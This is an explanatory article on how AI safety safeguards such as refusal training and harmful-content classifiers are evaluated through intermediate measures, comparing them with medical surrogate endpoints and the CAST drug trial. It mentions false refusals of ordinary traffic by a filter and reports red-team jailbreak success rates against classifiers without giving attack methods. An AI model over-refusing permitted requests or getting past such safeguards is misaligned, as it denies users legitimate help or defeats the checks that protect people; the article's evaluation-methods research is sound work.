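# Intermediate Measures as Stand-ins for Real Outcomes in Evaluating AI Safety Interventions

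## Why AI safety is judged by intermediate measures

An AI safety intervention is a change to an AI system, or to how people may use it, that aims to reduce harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, add filters, and limit who may use which features. They hope to change a final outcome, such as the number of injuries, deaths or completed attacks. But they nearly always report intermediate measures instead, such as how often the model refused, how many attempts to trick it failed, or how it scored on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). An intermediate measure stands in for the final outcome in the evaluation, and either lies earlier on the causal path to that outcome or merely correlates with it.

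Medicine also uses intermediate measures to judge whether a treatment changes the final outcome, and has an older name for them, surrogate endpoints. A drug trial may measure blood pressure, for example, as a stand-in for strokes. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a guidance page from the US drug regulator, gives the usual reasons for using a surrogate: strokes take a long time to study, and waiting for the clinical outcome would sometimes be unethical. The FDA also grades surrogates by their evidence. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation, a "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a validated one has strong clinical data. Blood pressure is validated because many trials of many different drugs showed that lowering it reduced strokes.

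### From a blocked answer to a prevented harm

Take one intervention, a filter that blocks dangerous answers. It is usually a second, smaller model (a classifier) that reads the user's request and the main model's answer, and stops the exchange if either looks like help with, say, building a weapon. The AI company Anthropic has run filters of this kind on its Claude models. Between such a filter and any injury it prevents lie four links:

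1. **The output.** The model answers or does not, and the answer contains something usable or does not.
2. **What the user learns.** The user may have known it already, may find it elsewhere, or may not understand it.
3. **What the user does.** A person with a dangerous answer may do nothing with it. A person without one may give up, or may try another model.
4. **The harm.** The attempt fails or succeeds, and somebody is hurt or nobody is.

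The filter acts only on the output. Its effect on the final outcome has to pass through the steps in between, and it can shrink at each one.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out this path as a calculation for a hypothetical developer. A red team (people whom the developer pays to get around the safeguards) works through a list of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of requests they fulfil against the hours they spend. The developer feeds those hours into a second curve, which relates the time a novice puts into an attack to its chance of success. The developer combines this with an estimate of how much time novices are willing to spend to get an expected level of harm, then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant had never been released. Only the red team's hours come from observing the safeguards at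 work. The later steps rely on expert surveys, and the argument also assumes that the red team is, on average, more competent than the novices they stand in for. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar method for computer crime. It starts with benchmark scores and estimates the attacker's chance of success, the number of attackers and the damage per attack to calculate expected annual losses. Writing the links down in this way lets a reader dispute each number separately, but it does not make the later links any easier to observe.

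### What each measure records

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the system blocks or answers with a phrase such as "I can't help with that". A refusal is the desired result on a list of dangerous requests, but it is mostly an error on ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on one of Anthropic's early filters, reports about 1.74% false refusals on live traffic for an improved version of the filter.

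The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that draw a harmful response from the model. On prompts sampled from red-teaming, *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a rate of about 14% for a model with safety training only, 2% with a filter on the input, and 0.5% with filters on both input and output. An attempt counted as a success if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies a stricter standard to the successor system, counting an attack only if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each scoring at least half of what an unprotected model would score. Both papers' measures assess only the text the model produces. The attack success rate also can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%, because, as *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*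 (2026) points out, a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing of use to an attacker.

Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, to decide which of thousands of answers are harmful. The score reflects the judge's reading of the text under the definition of harm in its instructions. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that 66 of 76 red-teaming papers reported an attack success rate and that only five developed their own definition of harm. They then ran eight automatic evaluators from those papers (LLM judges, classifiers and a simple search for refusal phrases) on identical answers. For the same 520 answers from one version of Meta's Llama-3, the evaluators' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's rate was 5.0%, but this is only a reference point because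 the annotator was one of the researchers working alone. Some of the spread came from errors. The evaluator with the highest rate flagged 34 answers that the annotator had passed, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The evaluators also differed in what they counted, since some check whether the model complied and others check whether the text could hurt anyone.

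Measuring uplift comes one step closer to real outcomes than testing model outputs. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with what they can do with other available tools. Researchers measure it by giving only some testers access to the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes these studies from tests of model outputs alone because a model can supply information that makes no difference to the person who receives it. Uplift studies still measure performance on a controlled, hypothetical task. Testers do not carry out an attack, so the results don't show whether a good plan would lead to one.

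Most evaluation stops well before that point. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations, as of December 2023, considered how people and the system interact. The share may have grown since.

Incident counts are closer to real outcomes than intermediate measures are, but they directly record only reports. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submitted reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A separate OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Much of the gap must come from how the two collect their cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains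 that an incident is counted only if someone detects the harm, recognises an AI failure in it, and leaves a record that survives. A rising count may also only mean that more people use the systems or that journalists pay more attention. For this reason, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides counts by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven by autonomous cars, and uses search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in attention.

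### Rare, late and with many causes

Harm could instead be measured directly, by giving the filter to half the users and comparing injuries between the two groups, but injuries are so rare that a difference would be hard to detect, as a short calculation shows.

Let p be the share of users who come to harm without the filter, and suppose that the filter halves it. The experimenter accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The standard formula for comparing two small proportions then gives the number of users needed in each arm:

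n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + p/2) ÷ (p/2)² ≈ 47 ÷ p

For a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000, each arm needs about 4.7 million people, or 9.4 million in all. The experimenter would expect 47 harms in the unfiltered arm and about 24 in the other, so the result would depend on about 70 cases. This assumes that the experimenter finds every case. If half go unnoticed, the arms must be twice as large. If the filter reduces harm by a tenth rather than a half, each arm needs about 150 million people. By the same formula, an experiment using the intermediate measure needs about 300 prompts per arm to detect a fall in the attack success rate from 14% to 7%.

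The largest chatbot services have more than 9.4 million users, so a company could conceivably run the experiment for a harm of this frequency if it were willing to leave millions of people unprotected. The experiment is not feasible for the harms that worry governments most, since a harm with a frequency of 1 in 100 million would require 4.7 billion people in each arm.

Another obstacle is that some harms build up over months of use. The standard example is emotional dependence on a chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues argue that understanding such risks will take more long-term studies than researchers have published, and the developer may well have replaced the model before a study's results arrive. Incident records also tend to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely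 produce a discrete event that anyone could report. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates single incidents, so it misses harm that accumulates across many.

Finally, a harm has many causes. An attack takes motive, money, materials and skill, and the police may intervene. If attacks fall in the year after a company installs a filter, the filter is one explanation among several. Incident records seldom help to separate these explanations. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* codes one primary failure per incident and does not count contributing ones. The usual remedy is random assignment, which spreads the other causes evenly across the groups with and without the filter, but these harms are too rare for such an experiment to be practical.

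### Four claims that people run together

There are good reasons to use intermediate measures, but we still need to know what would justify trusting one. "We validated the test" can mean at least four things. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) distinguishes these meanings for changes to products built on language models, such as a customer-support agent, and the same distinctions apply to the filter.

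| Claim | What one compares | Evidence it would take for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people | Single answers | Human and automatic labels for the same answers |
| The test ranks models correctly | Whole models | Test scores beside human assessments of the same models |
| The measure tracks outcomes among individuals | Users within one experiment | The answers each user obtained, and what that user went on to do |
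| Changes in the measure predict changes in harm | Interventions | Many filters, each with its effect on the measure and its effect on harm |

Validation normally checks only whether an evaluator agrees with people and how it ranks models, and neither result is reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports, from 6,442 human-checked samples, that LLM judges on average do little better than chance on adversarial material, although such judges usually show very high agreement with people on static test sets. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one evaluator rated Llama-3 safer than Llama-2 and another rated it less safe, while the human labels showed little difference.

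Even if both were secure, a developer deciding whether to install a filter would still need to know its treatment effect, meaning the difference it makes compared with not intervening, and whether its effect on the measure predicts its effect on harm. Knowing that the measure tracks harm well among individuals does not provide this information. Even if users who obtain fewer dangerous answers do cause less harm, one new filter may lower the attack success rate by blocking a trick that only hobbyists use, and another may lower it equally by blocking a trick that serious attackers depend on. The two filters would reduce harm by different amounts. Schultzberg proves that a measure can track harm among individuals even when effects on the measure don't predict effects on harm, and that the reverse is also possible. Both relationships have exact statistical conditions, which are stricter than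 the wording in the table.

Nobody can use red-teaming data to check even the claim about individuals, because the attacks come from contractors who were never going to hurt anyone, so there is no later conduct to compare with the score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) borrows a rule from medicine that a proxy supports conclusions about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the target population, which for the filter is people who intend harm.

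### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined how far current tests are from meeting such a standard. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics venues, along with preprints, and coded benchmarks in batches until new ones added nothing to their coding scheme. They reached that point at about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to check. The sample is therefore neither random nor complete, and they ask readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

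Their first criticism is that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only for risks that the designers had defined beforehand, for instance with a fixed list of known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). A filter can do well on such a list and still miss new jailbreaks. Only two benchmarks were designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen.

Second, 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures. The resulting score counts a rude remark the same as a working recipe for poison and doesn't reflect how often real users ask for either. Yu and colleagues show how much frequency matters using published results for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. It refused similar shares of test requests for sexual content (81%) and requests concerning violence or extremism (85%). But requests for sexual content were far more common in a large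 collection of real conversations. After weighting for this, the estimated exposure was about 1.2% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence. The collection may not be typical of all users, and exposure does not always lead to harm, but the difference is tenfold, so it would take large errors to erase it.

Yu and colleagues' third criticism is that benchmarks rely on chains of proxies. A benchmark designer turns an idea such as "toxicity" into a set of scenarios, the scenarios into model outputs, and the outputs into a number, and each step can lose part of what mattered. In their example, a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23. This does not show that harm to users has also halved, because the scale is typically unvalidated and its relation to what happens to people is unknown. Harm might have dropped by a tenth, or by more than half, and finding out would require data on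 both the score and the harm to users. The criticism rests on this missing evidence, since Yu and colleagues do not show a case in which the score fell and the harm stayed the same.

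## Statistical conditions for a valid surrogate

Since the 1980s, statisticians have tried to specify when an intermediate measure can serve as a surrogate endpoint. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reviews these methods for drug evaluation and divides them into two families. Causal-effects methods combine the intervention's effect on the measure with the measure's effect on the outcome. Causal-association methods study how treatment effects on the measure are associated with treatment effects on the outcome. The criteria can give different verdicts on the same intervention, as the hypothetical filter below illustrates.

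### A filter that improves the measure and increases the harm

Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot for harmful help in a year. Without a filter, 10,000 of them get a usable answer, and 2% of those do harm. The model refuses the other 90,000, and 0.1% of those do harm. The developer then installs a filter that reduces the number of people who get a usable answer to 4,000. The 6,000 people it newly blocks go to another tool, perhaps one with no safeguards and better instructions, and 4% of them do harm.

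| | People, no filter | Harmful acts | People, with filter | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a usable answer | 10,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Refused with or without the filter | 90,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
| Refused only because of the filter | – | – | 6,000 | 240 |
| Total | 100,000 | 290 | 100,000 | 410 |

The filter reduces the number of usable answers by 60%, but harm rises by 41%. A developer who knew only the figures from before the filter would have expected 4,000 × 2% + 96,000 × 0.1% = 176 harmful acts, a fall of 39%. This mistake would be easy to make because getting a usable answer does track harm among individuals. Without the filter, people who get an answer do harm 20 times as often as people who don't, and with the filter, about six times as often.

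A surrogate paradox occurs when an intervention improves a measure that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the medical example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats but increased cardiac deaths.

The filter increases harm only if the newly refused users do harm at a rate above 2%, the rate they would have had with the chatbot's answer. At 1%, the total would be 230 harmful acts, so the filter would prevent 60, about half of the 114 the developer expected. Substitution can therefore make a measure misleading even when the intervention still reduces harm.

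### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition. A surrogate is a measure for which a test of whether the intervention affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. Prentice worked with survival times, but the idea is easier to see with a yes-or-no outcome. Let Z be 1 with the filter and 0 without it, let S be the intermediate measure (whether the person got a usable answer), and let Y be 1 if the person does harm. The main criterion is then

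P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S)

Individual-level surrogacy means that once we know whether someone got an answer, also knowing whether the filter was on doesn't help us predict their risk any better. Prentice also requires that S provide some information about Y, and that the intervention's effects on S not cancel out in the average risk.

The reason for the main criterion becomes clear when we write the overall risk as a sum over the values of S:

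P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)

On the right-hand side, Z appears only in the distribution of S, so if the filter doesn't change who gets answers, it can't change the amount of harm.

The invented filter fails the criterion. People who get an answer do harm at a rate of 2% in both conditions, but among those who are refused, the rate is 90 in 90,000 (0.10%) without the filter and 330 in 96,000 (0.34%) with it. A researcher with these data would see that the filter changes the relation between refusal and harm. But the researcher must already have counted harmful acts in both conditions, and could simply have compared the totals, 290 without the filter and 410 with it. Checking a surrogate on one filter is therefore useful only if the result carries over to the next one.

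Prentice thought that a surrogate validated for one intervention would sometimes work for closely related ones, but did not expect any measure to work for all interventions. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for coronary heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, evidence that a measure is a valid surrogate for filters would not support using it for, say, identity checks on users.

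Even choosing the threshold for a yes-or-no measure can be difficult. Prentice's colleagues were looking for a definition of advanced breast cancer that could replace death in evaluations of screening programmes. It had to be broad enough that women without "advanced" cancer had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. These requirements conflict, and the same conflict arises in defining a "usable answer". If the threshold is high, people whose answers fall just below it still learn something dangerous, and the filter may change how many of them there are. If it is low, the category includes both trivial and dangerous answers, and the filter may change the proportion of each.

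Grading answers on a scale instead of passing or failing them creates another problem. Suppose that an LLM judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and that only answers scoring 10 lead to harm. Without a filter, 20% of answers score 5 and 1% score 10. With it, 5% score 5 and 2% score 10. The rest score 0 in both cases. The average score falls from 1.1 to 0.45 while harm doubles. Prentice's main criterion holds here, since risk depends only on the score, but comparing average scores would wrongly suggest that the filter reduces harm. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's working criteria match the original definition only for binary endpoints.

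Data can show that a surrogate fails the main criterion but can't establish that it meets it. If harm is rare, a study may find no difference between the arms because it has too few cases, so Prentice wanted biological or mechanistic arguments as well. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogates, and cited a large American prevention trial in which differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not lead to the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

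### How much of the effect goes through the measure

Few measures will capture the whole of an intervention's effect, so a natural next step is to estimate how much they capture. Weir and Taylor trace the proportion of the treatment effect explained to work by Freedman and colleagues in 1992. It is

PE = 1 − β_S ÷ β

where β is the treatment effect on the final outcome and β_S is the part that remains after adjusting for the intermediate measure. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the measure accounts for the whole effect, and 0 that it accounts for none.

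For the filter, β is 120 extra harmful acts. The adjusted effect, β_S, is 234, the difference between the 410 acts that occurred and the 176 we would expect from the change in access alone. This gives PE = 1 − 234 ÷ 120 = −0.95. A proportion of minus 95% has no sensible interpretation, but the researcher can at least see that something is wrong. Other failures are harder to notice. If an intervention has two side effects on harm that happen to cancel, β_S is zero and PE is a perfect 1. When the overall effect β is close to zero, small errors in it change PE greatly.

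Causal mediation analysis tries to give the two parts a causal meaning. Write S(z) for the value that a person's measure would take under intervention z, and Y(z, s) for the outcome if we set the intervention to z and the measure to s. The total effect then splits into

indirect effect: E[Y(0, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0))]

direct effect: E[Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(1))]

The indirect effect is the part of the intervention's effect on the real outcome that comes from changing the measure alone, and the direct effect is the rest. With an ideal surrogate, there is no direct effect.

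Estimating these quantities requires assuming that nothing unmeasured influences both the measure and the outcome. Randomising the filter does not guarantee this, because randomising a treatment removes confounding between treatment and outcome but not between surrogate and outcome (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*). Which users get an answer still depends on the users themselves. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* raises the same problem for Prentice's criteria, because comparing people who happen to have the same value of S is different from setting S by experiment.

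The problem matters a great deal for the invented filter, because two quite different mechanisms would produce the same table:

- **The filter provokes people.** An ordinary refusal by the model would have left the 6,000 with a risk of 0.1%. The filter's block message annoys them, or alerts them to the existence of better tools, and their risk rises to 4%. The indirect effect is then −114 harmful acts and the direct effect is +234.
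- **Determined people go elsewhere.** The 10,000 who got answers without the filter were more determined than the rest. If the chatbot refuses such a person for any reason, that person uses the other tool and has a 4% risk. The indirect effect is then the full +120, and there is no direct effect at all.

If provocation is the explanation, the developer could keep the filter and change the message. If determined users are the explanation, a new message won't help, and any other filter that turns away the same people will have the same result. The developer can't tell which explanation is true from the counts in the table, and would need an experiment on the refusals or data on how determined each user was.

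### Principal stratification

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a method that doesn't require estimating the measure's own effect. They group people by the pair (S(0), S(1)), the values the measure would take without and with the intervention. Random assignment can't change this pair, so the two arms remain comparable within each group, called a principal stratum.

As Weir and Taylor explain, Frangakis and Rubin set two requirements. One is that the measure should predict the outcome well in a future study that observes only the measure. The other is causal necessity, meaning that the intervention can change the outcome only in people whose measure it also changes. As a formula, for every value s,

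E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s] = 0

According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, a researcher would hope to find that the intervention has little or no effect on the outcome where S(0) = S(1), and some effect where they differ.

The invented filter has three such groups. Assume that the 6,000 people newly refused and the 4,000 who still get answers were equally dangerous without the filter. The 4,000 commit 80 harmful acts with or without it, and the 90,000 who are refused either way commit 90 in both conditions. Among the 6,000, harmful acts rise from 120 to 240. Harm changes only where access changes, so the filter satisfies causal necessity even though it fails Prentice's criterion and increases harm. Causal necessity restricts only who can be affected, so the effect can go in either direction. *Criteria for surrogate end points* shows more generally that a measure can qualify as a principal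 surrogate, or meet either of two other standard definitions, and still be open to the paradox.

In most studies, researchers also cannot observe which group a person belongs to. With the filter on, a refused person might belong to the 90,000 or to the 6,000, and nobody sees what would have happened with the filter off. Researchers therefore need further assumptions to estimate the effects. According to Margueritte and colleagues, most surrogacy criteria in the literature have this problem, and even infinitely many randomised trials would not show how the two individual effects vary together.

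AI developers have one advantage over drug researchers because they can run the filter silently for users in the unfiltered arm and record which answers it would have blocked. This gives both values of S for a single request. It works less well over a whole conversation, since a user who had been blocked might have reworded the request and succeeded.

### Three routes to the paradox

*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) examines how an intervention can improve a surrogate but harm the outcome. This can happen in three ways, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate.

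**Could the intervention have an opposing direct effect?** The provoking block message is one example. Another would be a filter that refuses questions about treating a poisoning along with questions about causing one. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* similarly explains that if a cancer drug's risk of lethal toxicity grows in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, patients may live no longer, even though the surrogate still predicts which of them survive longest.

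Confounding could explain the link between the measure and the outcome. Determined people are more likely both to get an answer out of a chatbot and to do harm, so the answers can seem more dangerous than they are. In the invented case, the answers are less dangerous than what those people find elsewhere.

**Could the intervention change the measure in people for whom it does not affect the outcome?** Suppose an update to the filter stops 6,000 curious people who would never hurt anyone, but opens a loophole that lets through 500 people with serious plans. Access falls by 5,500, and harm rises. The update still lowers access on average, and access still raises harm on average, but these averages come from different people. Without the loophole, the update would have had no effect on harm.

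If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", an evaluator can have more confidence in the measure. Answering them is a subjective judgement that must be based on knowledge of who the users are and what else they could do. For chatbots, the alternatives are especially hard to know because they change whenever another developer releases a model.

### From one intervention to the next

Prentice's criterion and the methods built on it apply within a single experiment. But a developer usually wants to use the measure on a filter that has no harm data yet. This requires evidence of trial-level surrogacy, meaning that effects on the measure predict effects on the final outcome across many interventions.

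Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, still worked with a single trial. One quantity they defined was the relative effect, β ÷ α, where α is the treatment effect on the measure and β is the treatment effect on the outcome. For the invented filter, access falls by 6 percentage points and harm rises by 0.12, so the relative effect is −0.02. To apply this ratio to another filter, we would have to assume that it is always the same, which we can't check with one trial.

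Two years later, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues therefore moved to a meta-analysis of many trials. Each trial i supplies a pair of effects, αᵢ and βᵢ, and the strength of the relationship between them is

R²_trial = Cov(α, β)² ÷ (Var(α) × Var(β))

R²_trial is the share of the variation across trials in the effects on the outcome that a linear regression on the effects on the measure explains. R²_indiv describes how closely the measure and the outcome are associated among individuals within trials.

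Schultzberg proves that the two kinds of surrogacy are logically independent by constructing a case in each direction. In one of them, the outcome within every experiment depends on the intervention only through the measure, as Prentice's criterion requires, but the strength and direction of that dependence vary from one intervention to the next. There are four equally likely kinds of intervention:

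| Effect on the measure | Change in outcome per unit of the measure | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

A researcher who studied any one of these would find a perfect surrogate by Prentice's criterion. But R²_trial is zero, and someone who learns that a new intervention has an effect of 2 on the measure has only an even chance of guessing whether it helps or harms.

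In the opposite case, an intervention of size δ adds δ to both the measure and the outcome, and each person's measure and outcome also contain separate random noise. The two treatment effects are always equal, so R²_trial is 1, but Prentice's criterion fails because the expected outcome still depends on the arm among people with the same measure. Suppose δ = 2 and two people, one in each arm, both score 1 on the measure. The expected outcome is 2 for the treated person and 0 for the untreated person. Within an arm, a person's measure doesn't help predict their outcome, but the noise averages out over thousands of people.

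These examples are constructed, and a real measure whose meaning flipped at random from one filter to the next would be surprising. They are useful because they show what is missing, a stable relationship between measure and outcome across interventions. If the outcome changed by the same amount per unit of the measure for all four interventions in the table, the effect on the measure would predict the effect on the outcome exactly. So evidence from individuals does carry over if the relationship is stable, but that stability needs its own evidence.

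Trial-level evidence is appealing in AI evaluation because nobody can match a red-team score to the same person's later conduct, and R²_trial requires only each intervention's average effects on the surrogate and the real outcome. However, it requires these effects for many interventions, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, estimating the effect on even one rare harm can take millions of users per arm.

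R²_trial also depends on which interventions are included in the calculation. Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that past interventions and the new one come from the same population. When this is false, pooling different types of intervention can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose a company's records contain equal numbers of small prompt changes and complete model replacements. Within each type, effects on the measure and on the outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. But the average effect on both is −3 for prompt changes and +3 for model replacements. In the pooled records, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so R²_trial = 81 ÷ 100 = 0.81. The measure looks excellent, but it is useless for distinguishing good prompt changes from bad ones, or good replacements from bad ones. Schultzberg considers the extreme form of this error to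 be validating a benchmark across models of very different capability and then using it for marginal product changes.

Because R²_trial squares the covariance, it can be near 1 even when improvement on the measure predicts harm. Sampling noise in the estimated effects can also make the relationship look weaker than it is. Germany's health technology institute has proposed fixed cut-offs for an acceptable value, but Weir and Taylor think context must matter too. As an alternative, they mention the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the measure that predicts a benefit in the final outcome.

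### The surrogate index

Waiting for many completed trials is often impossible. Economists face this problem when they evaluate policies whose effects take decades. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining several short-term measures into one forecast of the long-term outcome, and applied this method to a job training programme in California. According to *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026), the California study used short-term employment and earnings as surrogates for long-term labour market outcomes.

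The calculation has two steps. First, researchers take older data that include the final outcome and estimate the average outcome for people with background characteristics x and short-term measures s:

h(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

Then they apply this function to everyone in the new experiment, where the final outcome is still unknown, and compare the average forecasts in the two randomised arms:

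estimated effect = E[h(X, S) | Z = 1] − E[h(X, S) | Z = 0]

Margueritte and colleagues list three assumptions. Ignorability means that assignment to the intervention is as good as random among people with the same background characteristics. An experiment can guarantee this. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion applied to all the short-term measures and background characteristics together. Comparability means that the relationship between the short-term measures and the final outcome is the same in the old data as in the new experiment. Surrogacy is more plausible with many measures than with one, since an effect that bypasses one measure may show up in another.

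For the invented filter, data from the year before its installation would give h = 2% for people with an answer and 0.1% for people without. The index would forecast 176 harmful acts instead of 410. The developer might try to fix this by also measuring whether each person went on to use a different tool. But if nobody needed the other tool before the filter existed, the old data contain no such people, so the developer can't use them to estimate that group's risk. This problem will be common with safeguards, which are meant to put users in new situations.

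One remedy is to follow a random subsample until the final outcome is known and use those results to correct the forecast for everyone else. In large samples, Ji and colleagues' method for doing this is at least as precise as using only the people whose outcomes are known. It works well when outcomes are hard to measure but reasonably common. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, the subsample would have to be enormous to include enough cases.

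### Is a measure closer to the harm safer to trust?

People often assume that a measure is more trustworthy the closer it is to the mechanism of harm. They would therefore trust a test of whether users can carry out a dangerous task more than a test of whether the model answers a dangerous question.

A measure closer to the harm leaves less uncertainty about how much the harm falls. The path runs from the model's output to what the user learns, then to what the user does, and finally to the harm. If each step passes on between half and all of the proportional reduction in the step before it, a filter that cuts dangerous outputs by 60% could reduce harm by anywhere from 7.5% to 60%, because three steps remain. If the evaluator instead finds that dangerous actions fall by 60%, only one step remains and the range is 30% to 60%.

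*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) provides further support from medicine, using AI models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Even an accurate model's predictions can stand in for heart failure in a drug trial only if the way the drug works shows up in the recording. This concern doesn't arise when the AI system only automates the reading of the endpoint itself, for example by examining tissue samples for a tissue-based endpoint. Dean and colleagues also stress that nobody can test the condition without observing final outcomes, so a developer can't infer from high predictive accuracy that it holds.

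But the three-step calculation assumes that harm can arise only along that one path. Prentice discusses using deaths in the first two years of a trial as a surrogate for all deaths, which is about as close to the real outcome as a surrogate could get. Even then, the surrogate works only if the treatment has no influence on death rates after the second year. A drug with a slow toxic effect would do well on early deaths but badly on total deaths.

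Substitution creates the same difficulty for AI safeguards. Suppose the evaluator of the invented filter ignores outputs and counts only completed harmful acts in which the person used the chatbot's answer, so that no step between the answer and the harm goes untested. The count falls from 200 to 80, the same 60% reduction as in usable answers, while total harm still rises by 41%. The additional harm comes from people who used something else, and a measure that covers only the chatbot will miss it, however close to the injury that measure is taken.

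Measuring something further from the harm can therefore be better, provided that every route to the harm passes through it. If an attack requires a controlled chemical, attempts to buy it would include those by people who got their instructions from another tool, a book or a friend, so counting them would have picked up the users whom the filter drove elsewhere. The count would still miss any effect the filter has on how competently buyers proceed after the purchase. When two measures cover the same routes to harm, closeness to the harm is a good reason to prefer one over the other, but an evaluator has to check the routes first.

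## How surrogates have performed in medicine and online experiments

Medical researchers and online companies have often been able to compare surrogates with the outcomes they stood in for. Drug researchers have run trials that count deaths for treatments that had promising surrogate results, and online companies keep some experiments running for months after the first results. The surrogates predicted the outcome well in some of these comparisons and very badly in others.

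### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, so that the left ventricle sometimes contracts before it has filled. Doctors had good reasons to suppress these extra beats, which reduce the blood supply to other organs and can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is quickly fatal without treatment (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). Some drugs did suppress them. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients in which one intravenous dose of flecainide eliminated every extra beat for at least an hour.

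The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disturbance. By then, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack prevented sudden death.

CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that the trial excluded people with long or very fast runs of abnormal beats. The researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that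 patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die from a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9). A second trial, CAST II, tested another drug, moricizine, and also ended early because of excess deaths.

The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so Prentice's criterion must have failed. If a patient's risk had depended only on the number of extra beats, and fewer beats meant less risk, the drugs would have saved lives. But they also raised the risk of death directly, which is the first of VanderWeele's three routes to the surrogate paradox. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, conditions in which the drugs could apparently trigger the fatal rhythms they were supposed to prevent. The extra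 beats may also have been partly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, but we can't tell from CAST how much this mattered.

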